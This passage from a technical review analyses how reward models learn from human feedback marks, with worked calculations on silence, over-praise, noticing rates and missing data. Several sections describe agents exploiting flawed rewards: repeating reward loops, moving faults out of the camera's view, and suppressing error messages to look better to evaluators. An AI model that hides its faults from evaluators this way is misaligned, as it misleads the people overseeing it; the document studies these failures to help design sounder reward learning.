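Ignoring silence is the safest choice when designers know little about their trainers, but it wastes the most data. Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* uses a later version of TAMER that instead updates the model at every step, with or without feedback, so silence presumably counts as zero.

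### Too much praise

Trainers tend to give more reward than punishment, even when the agent is doing badly. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive the Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more positive feedback than negative, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game. The other had given equal amounts.

This does little harm to a TAMER agent, which only compares the feedback it predicts for each possible next action, but it can ruin an agent that adds up future rewards. Suppose a robot earns +1 for picking up a cup and −0.5 for dropping it. Each time it drops the cup and picks it up again, it gains 0.5, so it can earn more by repeating this forever than by putting the cup on the shelf and finishing the task. Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit*.

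Discounting limits the total reward an agent can get from a circuit, but may not limit it enough. At a discount factor of 0.99, a circuit that gives an average reward of 0.5 per step has a discounted return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, which could easily exceed the reward for reaching the goal.

Knox and Stone took 19 reward models learned from Mountain Car trainers and used each one to train new agents with different discount factors. With no discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car never reaching the top of the hill. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of them still performed this badly. The failing agents earned more predicted human reward than agents that reached the goal, so the failure came from what the models rewarded. Knox and Stone watched agents trained without discounting on five of the models, and all five drove in circuits.

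The original trainers had taught agents that maximized only immediate feedback, and might have trained a far-sighted agent differently. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment, in which 42 people trained a robot to find its way through a small grid, using one of five discount factors. The more weight the robot gave to future reward, the less often people succeeded in training it. Successful trainers of far-sighted robots gave proportionally more punishment, which suggests that some of them had adapted. One complained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

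Even so, 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one positive circuit. A later paper by the same researchers gives a lower proportion, 66.7%, but this seems to be a mistake, because 66.7% was the share of trainers in the original study who gave mostly positive feedback.

Knox and Stone's later paper, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, tests a simple remedy. Repeating a circuit can earn the robot more reward than reaching the goal, partly because reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the rewards. When the researchers returned the robot to the start after each success and let the rewards continue, people could train it successfully even with a discount factor of 0.99. The remedy worked less well when the robot updated its estimates mostly for nearby locations, as many algorithms do in larger tasks.

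DeepMind's design offers some protection, because the agent earns reward only when its utility rises. In the cup episode from the first section, the drop and the recovery cancelled out. But this depends on people marking both halves of the loop. If annotators reward a robot for taking a cup out of the cupboard and don't notice it putting the cup back, the reward model could learn that taking cups out raises utility and putting them back doesn't lower it. The robot could then earn reward by doing both repeatedly, unless the model had also learned from longer stretches of the recording that the repetition was pointless.

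### Feedback that depends on the agent's record

Trainers also judge an action by what they have come to expect from the agent. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats).

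The dog wasn't really learning. In its first two walks it behaved badly by crossing the green squares, behaved tolerably by taking a safe but roundabout route, or behaved well by taking the shortest safe route. Everyone then saw the same third walk, along the roundabout route. This is how people rated its first step:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
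| Tolerable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse praised the same step that the others criticized. The difference between the second and third groups was not significant.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles a quantity in reinforcement learning called the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

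A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual. Suppose three ways of clearing a table are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle one has an advantage of about +1 if the robot nearly always picks the worst, but about −1 once the robot has learned to pick the best.

The COACH algorithm treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage and uses it directly to make actions more or less likely. Like the original TAMER, it makes no update when the trainer is silent. This suits trainers who stop praising a familiar success, because an action the agent always takes has an advantage of zero.

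TAMER can go wrong in this situation because it treats each response as a sample of how much reward the action deserves. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot. They used a rapid burst of rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, and they gave it a single reward. This was so far below the model's prediction that staying still now scored lower than driving forward, so the robot drove forward. In COACH, any reward makes the rewarded action more likely. The same robot learned five behaviours with COACH in under two minutes each, although the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked.

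Feedback that depends on an agent's past performance is a problem for a reward model trained on marks from several stages of the agent's training. A clumsy agent might earn a positive mark for putting a cup down near the shelf, and a skilled one a negative mark. The model is then trained on contradictory labels for the same behaviour, with nothing to show that the annotator's standards had changed. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, recommend giving recent feedback more weight for this reason. That would help a model match its trainer's current standards, but it would also make the model forget faults that were marked only in an early round.

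### Comparing moments a few seconds apart

A more recent approach, *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), keeps the old feedback but compares only moments that are close together. Ji and Chen used recordings of 50 people who had guided agents through bowling, a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. Each person had rated the agent continuously for five or ten minutes per game, on a scale from −1 to 1. When Ji and Chen grouped similar stretches of behaviour, they found that the same person's ratings within a group often varied widely.

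They attribute this to changing expectations, since people may praise an agent for exploring early on and later expect it to head for the goal. Their plots don't show when each rating was given, so the plots alone can't rule out carelessness.

Ji and Chen assume that a person's standards stay about the same for five seconds. Within each five-second window, they take ten short clips and compare the ratings of every pair, which gives 45 comparisons. A pair counts as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. Otherwise, the clip with the higher rating counts as preferred. They fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to the comparisons and use it to continue training the agent after the person has left.

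For the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, the new method did better in all three games than GUIDE, an earlier method that predicts the ratings themselves. Performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed the five-second limit, which supports their assumption about standards. With all 50 people included, however, the new method did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt.

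Ji and Chen got the best results by combining feedback from different people. They trained a separate reward model for each person, had all 50 models vote on every pair of clips, and used the average vote as the label for training a final model. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, agents trained this way beat agents trained with expert-designed rewards. Using the average vote also worked better than using the majority vote.

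Averaging the votes preserves weak signals about inconspicuous faults that majority voting among annotators tends to remove. If 5% of the models vote for a clip with the cupboard closed and the rest rate the two clips equally, the label is 0.525 rather than 0.5, which would indicate a tie.

The five-second window makes slow changes harder to learn from, though. A slowly filling sink looks much the same in every five-second clip. DeepMind's loss compares moments from anywhere in an episode, so a model trained with it can learn from a change that takes a minute.

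### From live trainers to annotators

Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, tested whether people give different feedback when they don't think they are teaching. Students watched an agent play Tetris and gave it positive or negative feedback. The researchers told 27 of them that the agent was learning from them, and told another 30 to critique a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and agents learned about equally well from both groups' feedback. The researchers had mostly expected the teachers to give much less feedback once the agent was playing reasonably well.

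This is the best reason to expect annotators to share trainers' habits. It isn't conclusive, because the critics still responded in real time, whereas most annotators can pause and rewind.

Differences in what people mean by silence should persist without a live learner, since they don't depend on one. Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers judged recordings and left almost a third of the moves unmarked. The excess of praise probably persists too, although Knox and colleagues compared how often people gave feedback, not how much of it was positive. To check for excessive praise, a team would need to compare its counts of positive and negative marks with an independent record of successes and mistakes.

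Annotators are also likely to judge an agent against its past performance. The dog in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment followed a script, so people's standards shifted from watching it rather than from teaching it. An annotator who watches twenty recordings of a clumsy robot may come to praise things they would criticise in a better one. Mixing recordings of different agents would at least stop standards from rising and falling with each new version.

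Reaction delay should mostly not carry over to annotations of recordings. An annotator who has rewound the recording to click on the exact moment of a drop has already corrected for the delay, and a TAMER-style correction would move an accurate mark 0.2 to 0.6 seconds too early. Annotators also have little reason to reward an action before it happens, because a robot in a recording can't respond to encouragement.

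A decline in feedback over time is harder to predict. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers may give less feedback because the agent has improved or because they are tired. In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues found that people gave more feedback when the agent responded to silence by deliberately choosing worse actions. A recorded agent can't respond this way, but annotators can still get tired. A team could measure the effect of fatigue by giving its annotators the same recordings at the start and end of different shifts and comparing the number of marks.

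## Calculation: what a reward model learns from selective marks

Annotators and trainers leave many moments unmarked, but a reward model still has to score them. DeepMind published its loss function in enough detail to estimate the resulting scores. The calculations below are original except where a source is cited. They describe an idealised model with unlimited data, and nobody has tested them on a trained model.

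### One behaviour, often or seldom marked

Take a recording in which only one thing happens, such as a robot lifting a cup. Annotators mark it as positive with probability p₊, mark it as negative with probability p₋, and leave it blank with probability p₀. Let d be the step in utility, meaning the score just after the behaviour minus the score just before. Under DeepMind's loss, the expected loss is:

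L(d) = −p₊ log σ(d) − p₋ log σ(−d) + p₀·C·d²

Training settles where the derivative is zero:

p₊(1 − σ(d)) − p₋σ(d) = 2·C·p₀·d

The left side is the net push from the marks, and the right side is the pull of the blanks towards no change.

Set C = 1 and suppose nobody marks the behaviour as negative. With a noticing rate of 0.9, the equation becomes 0.9(1 − σ(d)) = 0.2d, which gives d ≈ 1.11. With a noticing rate of 0.1, it becomes 0.1(1 − σ(d)) = 1.8d, which gives d ≈ 0.027. Two equally valuable acts get rewards that differ about 40-fold, although one gets only nine times as many marks. The gap in rewards is larger because the rarely noticed act also has nine times as many blanks, and every blank pulls its score towards zero.

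When the noticing rate is low, d is close to p₊/(4·C·p₀), so the reward depends on the odds of a mark. Mistakes work the same way with the sign reversed. If annotators mark 90% of dropped cups and 5% of open doors, the penalty is 1.11 for a dropped cup and 0.013 for an open door, an 85-fold difference.

These figures depend heavily on C, for which *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives no value:

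| C | Step at a 90% noticing rate | Step at a 10% noticing rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.58 | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.74 | 0.24 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.027 | 41 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.0028 | 73 |

DeepMind's training compares every pair of times in a recording. This makes no difference when there is only one event, because a utility curve that is flat except for one step of size d minimises the loss for every pair.

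With several events, the pairs overlap. Suppose a recording contains two good acts, with noticing rates of 90% and 10%, and the loss compares three moments: one before both acts, one between them and one after. A mark on the first act also raises the score across the pair that spans both, so the second act gets a little of the credit. If annotators notice the acts independently and C = 1, the steps are 1.13 and 0.031, still a 36-fold difference. Real recordings contain many more events, and one network has to fit them all, so these numbers indicate only the direction and rough size of the distortion.

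### Without a penalty on blanks

If C = 0, the loss ignores unmarked stretches and the solution is simple:

d = ln(p₊/p₋)

The noticing rate now cancels out. An act that gets 81% positive and 9% negative marks has a step of ln 9, or about 2.2, and so does an act that gets 9% positive and 1% negative marks. With limited data, the estimate for the second act would be less reliable, but it would not be biased towards zero.

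However, the size of the step now reflects how much annotators agree. Suppose a robot picks a toy off the floor, and 99 of every 100 marks are positive. The step is 4.6. Suppose it also moves a pan off a hot burner without being asked, and only 60 of every 100 marks are positive because some annotators consider the action irrelevant. That step is 0.41, even if moving the pan prevented a fire. If annotators never disagree, the formula has no finite answer, and d keeps growing until something else in training stops it.

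Lowering C therefore reduces the bias against inconspicuous events but doesn't make the reward reflect their importance. For that, annotators would have to record how much each event matters.

### A visible success with a hidden cost

Suppose the robot from the cup example can either close the cupboard door, which takes one second, or leave it open. The shelf is two seconds from the cupboard. Annotators mark 90% of cups placed on the shelf and 5% of doors left open, and C = 1. At ten steps per second, with DeepMind's discount factor of 0.96, the shelf reward of 1.11 is worth 0.49 if the robot leaves the cupboard immediately and 0.33 if it closes the door first. Closing the door would lose 0.16 of reward to avoid a penalty of 0.013, so the robot learns to leave it open. If annotators noticed open doors as often as cups on shelves, the penalty would be 1.11 and the robot would learn to close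 the door.

The agent can also get more reward by making a fault harder to see. If annotators notice a fault 90% of the time when it is in view and 10% of the time when it is at the edge of the picture, moving it to the edge raises the agent's reward by 1.09. In the Playhouse, annotators watched through the agent's camera, and the reward model scored the same images. An agent that looked away as it knocked something over would have hidden the fault from both the annotators and the reward model.

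In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for people who compare whole episodes but see only part of what happens. Training on these comparisons favours the agent that looks best to the evaluator. If that agent isn't truly the best, it must have at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, it looks better than the best agent because people overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, it gives up real performance so that people underestimate it less.

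One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. A user who sees a log with no errors has to guess whether the installation failed silently or the agent never attempted it. If the user isn't suspicious enough of hidden errors, the agent learns to hide them.

When comparing two episodes, an evaluator who suspects a hidden fault in one can guard against it by choosing the other. In event marking, an annotator with the same suspicion who sees nothing to click on leaves a blank, which DeepMind's loss treats as no change.

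### Gains and losses in the same stretch

Because DeepMind's loss drops any pair of moments with marks of both signs between them, no comparison ever weighs a gain against a loss.

Suppose a robot breaks a vase while putting a cup on a shelf. Annotators mark 90% of the successes and 80% of the breakages. With C = 1, the success adds 1.11 to the utility and the breakage subtracts 0.67. The model scores the whole episode 0.44 higher than doing nothing, only because annotators marked a slightly larger share of the successes than of the breakages.

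Pairs of moments that span both events could have corrected this, but the loss drops a pair when annotators mark both events. If annotators notice the two events independently, they mark both 72% of the time. Another 18% of the time they mark only the success, so the pair counts as evidence that the robot ended up better off, and 8% of the time they mark only the breakage. As a result, 69% of the remaining marked pairs favour breaking the vase. For a success noticed 90% of the time and an open door noticed 5% of the time, the figure is 99%.

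Nie and colleagues keep some of these comparisons. When a robot drops a cup and recovers it, their annotators identify a state before the drop and a state after the recovery, and they count it as recovered only if the robot has regained its earlier level of progress. For a moment during the setback with predicted progress p, the loss is:

[p − min(p_before, p_recovered) + m]², or zero if the bracket is negative

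For example, if progress is 0.6 both before and after the setback and the margin m is 0.1, the loss penalises the model until it scores the setback at 0.5 or lower. The researchers exclude comparisons that the video doesn't clearly support. But m comes from a training rule, not from a judgement of how much progress the robot lost, so the loss function doesn't distinguish a small setback from a large one either.

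### Adding up the rewards

DeepMind's reward for each step is the change in utility, so without discounting the intermediate scores cancel:

(U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (U_T − U_{T−1}) = U_T − U₀

The total is the same whether the robot takes ten seconds or ten minutes to reach the final score.

Discounting makes timing matter again. At 0.96 per step, a reward that arrives 25 steps later keeps 36% of its value, so the agent earns more by finishing quickly. A delayed penalty shrinks in the same way, so if the robot gains 1 now and loses 1 after 25 steps, its discounted return is 0.64.

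An identity in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) helps to show what the agent is maximising. It splits a discounted difference in scores into a plain difference and a remainder. Rearranged for DeepMind's reward, with γ as the discount factor, it reads:

U_{t+1} − U_t = (γU_{t+1} − U_t) + (1 − γ)U_{t+1}

Over an episode, the discounted sum of the first part reduces to γ^T·U_T − U₀, which depends only on the starting utility, the final utility and the episode's length. The second part adds 4% of the agent's current utility to its reward at every step. The agent therefore does best by reaching a high utility early and keeping it, and it has a reason to postpone anything that annotators will mark as a mistake.

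Reinforcement learning researchers use rewards like the first part to give an agent hints, a method called *potential-based reward shaping*. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding a reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a task's existing reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, whatever scores the function Φ gives to the situations s and s′. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this addition changes the return of every policy by the same amount from a given starting point.

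Nie and colleagues add the discounted change in their progress score, γp_{t+1} − p_t, to a separate reward for completing the task, and set the score to zero once the task has ended. A misjudged drop in the score can then slow learning but, in theory, can't change which behaviour is best. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example from navigation, where episodes that end in lava and episodes that end at the goal earn the same total from this added reward, known as shaping, so only the task reward separates them. DeepMind's agent doesn't have this protection, because the change in utility is its entire reward during reinforcement learning. Wrong marks can therefore change which behaviour is best.

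This protection fails when an episode stops in a state with a nonzero score, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out, and a fixed time limit can easily cause that. It also can't make up for something the task reward omits, so a robot with a perfect reward for putting cups on shelves still has no reason to close the cupboard.

### When repetition pays

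Whether positive circuits like those in the Mountain Car experiments can arise in DeepMind's design depends on whether U scores the current state or the whole history.

Suppose annotators mark 90% of the times a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and 10% of the times it pointlessly puts one back. If U depends only on the current state, it gives one score to a cup in the hand and another to a cup in the cupboard, so taking the cup out raises U by the same amount that putting it back lowers it. If the two acts are equally common and C = 1, training settles on a compromise of about 0.22 in each direction. Taking the cup out and putting it back therefore adds nothing overall, and with discounting the robot does better to take the cup out and keep it.

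DeepMind's U scores the whole history, so it can be higher when the robot holds the cup for the second time than for the first. Taking the cup out can then add 1.11 each time, while putting it back subtracts only 0.027. If each loop takes five seconds, the robot can complete sixty in a five-minute episode and add 65 to U. Taking the cup out once and putting it on the shelf adds 2.2.

Discounting removes most, but not all, of that advantage. At ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.96, looping forever is worth about 1.27. Putting the cup on the shelf is worth more if the robot can get there within 48 steps, or about five seconds; otherwise, looping is worth more.

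Scoring the whole history could also prevent the loop. If annotators marked repeated acts as irrelevant, the model could learn that taking the same cup out again achieves nothing. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the guarantee for shaping still holds when the scores depend on every state the agent has visited. The danger comes from using a history-based score as the whole reward when annotators notice one half of a loop more than the other.

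### Harmless and harmful silence

Many unmarked actions don't need a mark. In the cup episode, nobody marked the robot opening the cupboard, so DeepMind's loss pulls the reward for that action towards zero. But annotators do mark taking out the cup, which the robot can't do without opening the cupboard. If the cup comes out 25 steps later, reinforcement learning can credit the opening with 36% of the 1.11 reward, or about 0.40. The agent only has to try both opening the cupboard and leaving it shut often enough to learn the difference.

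Silence does harm when no later mark carries the missing information, or when the mark comes too late:

| Unmarked behaviour | Later consequence | Can training restore the credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the cupboard | Annotators mark the cup coming out 25 steps later | Yes, at 36% of its value |
| Leaving the door open | Nobody marks anything | No |
| Leaving a toy on the stairs | Someone trips after the recording ends | No |
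| Running a bath without testing it | Annotators mark a scald three minutes later | Not in practice, because discounting reduces the penalty to almost nothing |

At ten steps per second, a consequence only ten seconds away is discounted to less than 2% of its value. A higher discount factor would give later consequences more weight but also increase the return from loops.

Prevented harm falls between these cases. Suppose a pan handle left sticking out causes an accident once in a hundred times, and annotators mark 90% of accidents. The robot can learn from the accidents that turning the handle inward is worthwhile, but with C = 1 the average benefit is only 0.011, even before discounting. If 5% of annotators mistakenly mark the turn itself as irrelevant and the rest leave it blank, the penalty is 0.013, which outweighs the benefit and teaches the robot to leave the handle sticking out.

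### Marks as missing data

Statisticians have long studied what can go wrong when values are missing from a dataset. They distinguish three situations, which *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) defines in terms of what the absence depends on. Each has a counterpart in event marking if the missing value is the annotator's verdict on a moment:

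| Type of missing data | What the absence depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing in the data | A software fault deletes one mark in ten |
| Missing at random | Only things the data records | Annotators miss more at the edge of the picture, and the data records where each event happened |
| Missing not at random | The missing value itself, or something else unrecorded | Annotators skip a fault because it looks minor |

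Statisticians call a missing value *self-masking* when the value causes its own absence, as in the last example. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), almost all available software assumes one of the first two situations, and the assumptions behind them are not visible in the data. We can still recover some quantities when data is missing not at random, but only with a model of why the values are missing.

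Positive-unlabeled learning, a branch of machine learning, deals with a very similar problem. The learner has some confirmed positive examples, such as patients with a diagnosis, and many unlabelled ones. An unlabelled example may be truly negative, or it may be a positive that nobody labelled (Bekker and Davis, 2018, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*). For event marks, a fault can be treated as a positive, and its noticing rate is the probability that it gets labelled.

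If annotators mark every kind of fault at the same rate, ranking behaviours by how often they get marked still gives the right order. For example, if annotators catch half the faults of each kind, the probability of a mark is always half the probability of a fault. Unequal rates can reverse the order. Suppose an open door is always a fault and gets marked 5% of the time, while a clumsy grip is a fault 30% of the time and gets marked in 90% of those cases. Annotators then mark 5% of open doors and 27% of clumsy grips, even though open doors are faults more often.

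Bekker and Davis describe one condition under which the order can stay the same despite unequal noticing rates. Less clear-cut positives must be less likely to get a label, and nothing else may affect that chance. Annotators would meet this condition if they missed only borderline faults, but not if they missed an obvious fault because it was quiet or off to one side.

### Recovering value when the noticing rate is unknown

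Designers can correct for the noticing rate if they know it for each kind of event. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls the problem "ill-defined" when the rates are unknown, because a low chance of being positive and a low chance of being labelled explain a missing label equally well. If annotators mark a door 5% of the time, for example, it could be a fault they nearly always miss or a harmless thing they occasionally criticise.

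Research on search engines shows when the two explanations can be separated. People click on a result only if they notice it and find it relevant, so researchers write the probability of a click as a product:

P(click) = P(noticed) × P(relevant)

*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that click data determines relevance, up to a common scale, if and only if a particular graph is connected. The graph has a point for each condition that affects noticing, such as a position on the page, and a line between two points if the same kind of result has appeared under both conditions.

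For a robot, the two conditions could be the centre and the edge of the picture. If annotators mark 90% of drops in the centre and 45% at the edge, they notice things half as often at the edge. A fault that they mark 5% of the time at the edge should therefore be marked 10% of the time in the centre. But if open doors were the only events at the edge, nothing would connect the two conditions, and the 5% would remain ambiguous.

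*Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) gives an example with four search results, A to D. A and B swap places at the top of the page, and C and D swap places at the bottom. Even someone who knew every click probability exactly could work out the relevance of A and B but only that C is twice as relevant as D.

A model can fit such data perfectly and still estimate relevance wrongly. Chen and colleagues simulated a dataset whose graph had two disconnected pieces and trained three standard methods on it. All three predicted clicks almost without error, but their estimates of relevance correlated with the truth at only 0.58 to 0.83. Joining the pieces with data from one well-chosen swap raised the correlations to between 0.98 and 1.00. Assuming that two similar positions had the same noticing rate raised them to 0.975 without new data. The problem also occurs in practice, since the graph for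 a large set of real search logs had 2,900 disconnected pieces.

This approach has a serious limitation for event marks, because it can correct for where an event happens but not for how conspicuous the event is. If an open door is easy to overlook wherever it appears, moving it around the picture won't separate the two explanations.

Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, show that both probabilities can be recovered under the stronger assumption that each follows a logistic curve and the two curves have different parameters. The estimates are only as reliable as this assumption, and annotators' attention may not follow a logistic curve.

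Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, apply similar ideas to reward models for chatbots. Their data records only whether a user took an action such as copying an answer, and satisfied users often do nothing. They train one network to estimate whether the user liked the answer and another to estimate whether the user would act, then use both to interpret silence. In terms of faults, if r is the estimated probability of a fault and e is the noticing rate, their reasoning gives:

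P(fault, given silence) = r(1 − e) / (1 − re)

If a fault had a 50% chance of having happened, annotators' silence lowers that chance to 9% when they notice 90% of such faults, but only to 49% when they notice 5%.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by hiding labels in existing preference datasets. On one of them, when only 10% of liked answers led to an action, their model explained about 65 percentage points more of the variation in preferences than a model that treated silence as dislike. When 90% did, the advantage shrank to 10 points. The method did best at every rate they tried. But they prove it is unbiased only if its estimates of who liked the answer and who would act are correct, and the silence in these tests was simulated.

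The uncertainty may remain even if a model allows for unknown noticing rates. Lang and colleagues show that when people see only part of what happens, the true values can remain undetermined even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of those people's beliefs. Suppose an evaluator sees a cup on a shelf and thinks there is a 50% chance that the cupboard is open. Their choices reveal only the average value of the two possibilities. If that average is 1, the value could be 2 with the cupboard closed and 0 with it open, or the other way round. In four small simulated tests, allowing for what the evaluator couldn't see produced the best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Ordinary training failed in all four.

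The most direct solution is to measure the noticing rate. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* suggests using known positive cases for each condition that affects labelling. An annotation team could create such cases by planting faults in its recordings, then count how many get marked. It would need about 475 planted open doors to measure a 5% noticing rate to within two percentage points.

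Weighting each mark by the inverse of the measured rate corrects only part of the problem. With C = 1, counting every open-door mark 20 times raises the penalty from 0.013 to 0.23. The same correction raises the penalty for a dropped cup from 1.11 to 1.18, which is still about five times the open-door penalty. The remaining difference comes from the blanks, so the team would also have to give blanks less weight wherever annotators were likely to have missed something.

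## Experiments that fit reward models to human judgements

The calculations so far describe an ideal reward model. Researchers have also fitted real reward models to human or simulated judgements and measured how well the models, and the agents trained with them, performed. Most of these experiments use comparisons between clips or scores for whole episodes, so they show more about how people combine what they saw than about what they missed.

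The standard reward model for comparisons scores every step separately and adds up the results:

U(clip) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action, and H is the number of steps. The Bradley-Terry formula then compares the two clips' totals. Adding up rewards this way assumes that a step's reward doesn't depend on what happened earlier and that every step counts equally. The first assumption doesn't hold if a person gives less credit for picking up a cup that the robot has just dropped, nor does the second if they follow the peak-end rule.

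### A hidden state that builds up

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, drop the first assumption by giving the reward model a memory:

U(episode) = Σ r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), where h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

The hidden state h summarises the episode so far, and the function δ updates it at each step. A recurrent network learns r and δ from only a total score for each episode.

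In one of five tasks, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, but the data record only the agent's position. A model without memory can't distinguish an agent with the key from one without it, and its mean squared error in predicting total scores was 7.76. Three models with memory had errors between 0.36 and 0.49.

The model with the lowest of those errors predicts a running total and takes the change at each step as the reward, much as DeepMind's agent is rewarded for changes in utility. Yet the average error of its step rewards was 0.010, close to the 0.011 of the model without memory and well above the 0.001 of the model that predicted step rewards best. A reward model can therefore predict the verdict on an episode well and still assign reward to the wrong moments. Early and colleagues think this happened because the step rewards were not checked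 during training. DeepMind's loss compares moments within an episode, which should help, though only near the moments that annotators marked.

Agents trained with the best reward model also performed best. In the hardest task, a spacecraft had to land, wait, take off again and hover, and only these agents reliably learned to hover.

A program supplied all the scores, so these results don't show that people judge episodes this way. Early and colleagues also tested the models with imperfect scores by randomly swapping labels between episodes. On all but one measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best model did as badly as the model without memory given perfect labels. But random errors partly cancel out, unlike a bias that all annotators share.

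A hidden state can represent such a bias. Take the clumsy robot from the section on whole episodes, whose five minutes were worth 4, 4, 9, 4 and 8 and whose peak-end score was 8.5. If h stores the best minute so far and the latest minute, the model can recalculate the peak-end score after each minute and count the change as reward:

| Minute | Private score | Peak-end score so far | Step reward |
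|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | +4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | +5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.5 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 8.5 | +2 |

The step rewards add up to 8.5. An agent trained on them would learn to produce one brilliant moment and a good finish. Early and colleagues raise this problem and leave open whether an agent should maximise rewards that include a person's bias, but they argue that the reward model has to represent the bias either way.

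But a model can represent a bias without identifying it as a bias. As they point out, the mathematics is the same whether the hidden state is in the world, like the key, or in the evaluator's mind, like a memory of the best minute. Someone who wants to remove the bias must decide which parts of the hidden state to remove, and can't do that from the scores alone.

### Learned weights on moments

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, drop both assumptions. Their model gives each moment a reward and a weight:

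U(clip) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

The reward r_t depends on the clip up to step t, while the weight w_t depends on the whole clip, including what happens after step t. In their network the weights add up to 1, so U is a weighted average. With equal weights, the clumsy robot gets its plain average of 5.8. With weights of one half on the third and fifth minutes and zero elsewhere, it gets the peak-end score of 8.5. The formula can therefore describe both kinds of judge in the psychology experiments.

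The researchers themselves compared clips, making 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task, and used the resulting reward models to train agents from existing recordings. The table shows average scores for three groups of tasks. The first two rows use a scale where 100 is expert performance, and the last gives success rates in percent.

| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | No memory, equal weights | Memory, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
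|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Preference Transformer came closest to the benchmark's reward in all three groups. It also learned from 300 comparisons to make a one-legged robot do double backflips, which a model without memory failed to do.

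The learned weights may not be the reason Preference Transformer did well. The model with memory and equal weights used an older kind of network, so the two models differed in both network and weighting. Preference Transformer also did well when a program chose between clips by adding up step rewards equally, where there were no unequal weights to learn. The people giving feedback were robotics experts who knew the tasks well, so they may have noticed more than paid annotators would.

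The researchers' choices differed from the program's. In a maze, the researchers could see that the agent was facing the right way, but the program did not detect this. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated feedback can be misleading, a warning that applies to several of the experiments below.

### Does a high weight mean that a moment mattered?

Kim and colleagues plotted the weights for two clips of a four-legged robot in a maze. In the successful clip, the weight rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal, and in the failed clip it rose when the robot flipped over. They call these moments "critical events".

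Both moments mattered to the outcome. A robot on its back isn't going to reach the goal. But flipping over is also the most striking event in the clip, so the weight would have risen there whether the evaluators were responding to its consequences or just to how it looked.

The reward model learns only from people's choices, and gives a high weight to whatever helps predict them. Suppose a robot drops a plastic cup with a clatter in one clip and silently leaves the gas on in another. If evaluators hear the clatter and overlook the gas, they will prefer the second clip. A model that puts nearly all its weight on the clatter then predicts their choices perfectly, and it gives the gas no weight, as it would a moment that really was unimportant.

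The choices also leave the weights and rewards ambiguous, because they depend on each weight multiplied by its reward. A drop with a weight of 0.5 and a reward of −2 lowers the clip's score by 1, and so does a drop with a weight of 0.1 and a reward of −10. Kim and colleagues discard the weights when they train the agent, so the agent loses 2 for dropping the cup in the first case and 10 in the second. Discarding the weight removes a bias if it captured only how striking the drop was, but if it captured how much people cared, discarding it removes what they were trying to teach. The network's design limits how it can divide the product between weight and reward, but nothing ensures that the weight captures salience and the reward captures importance.

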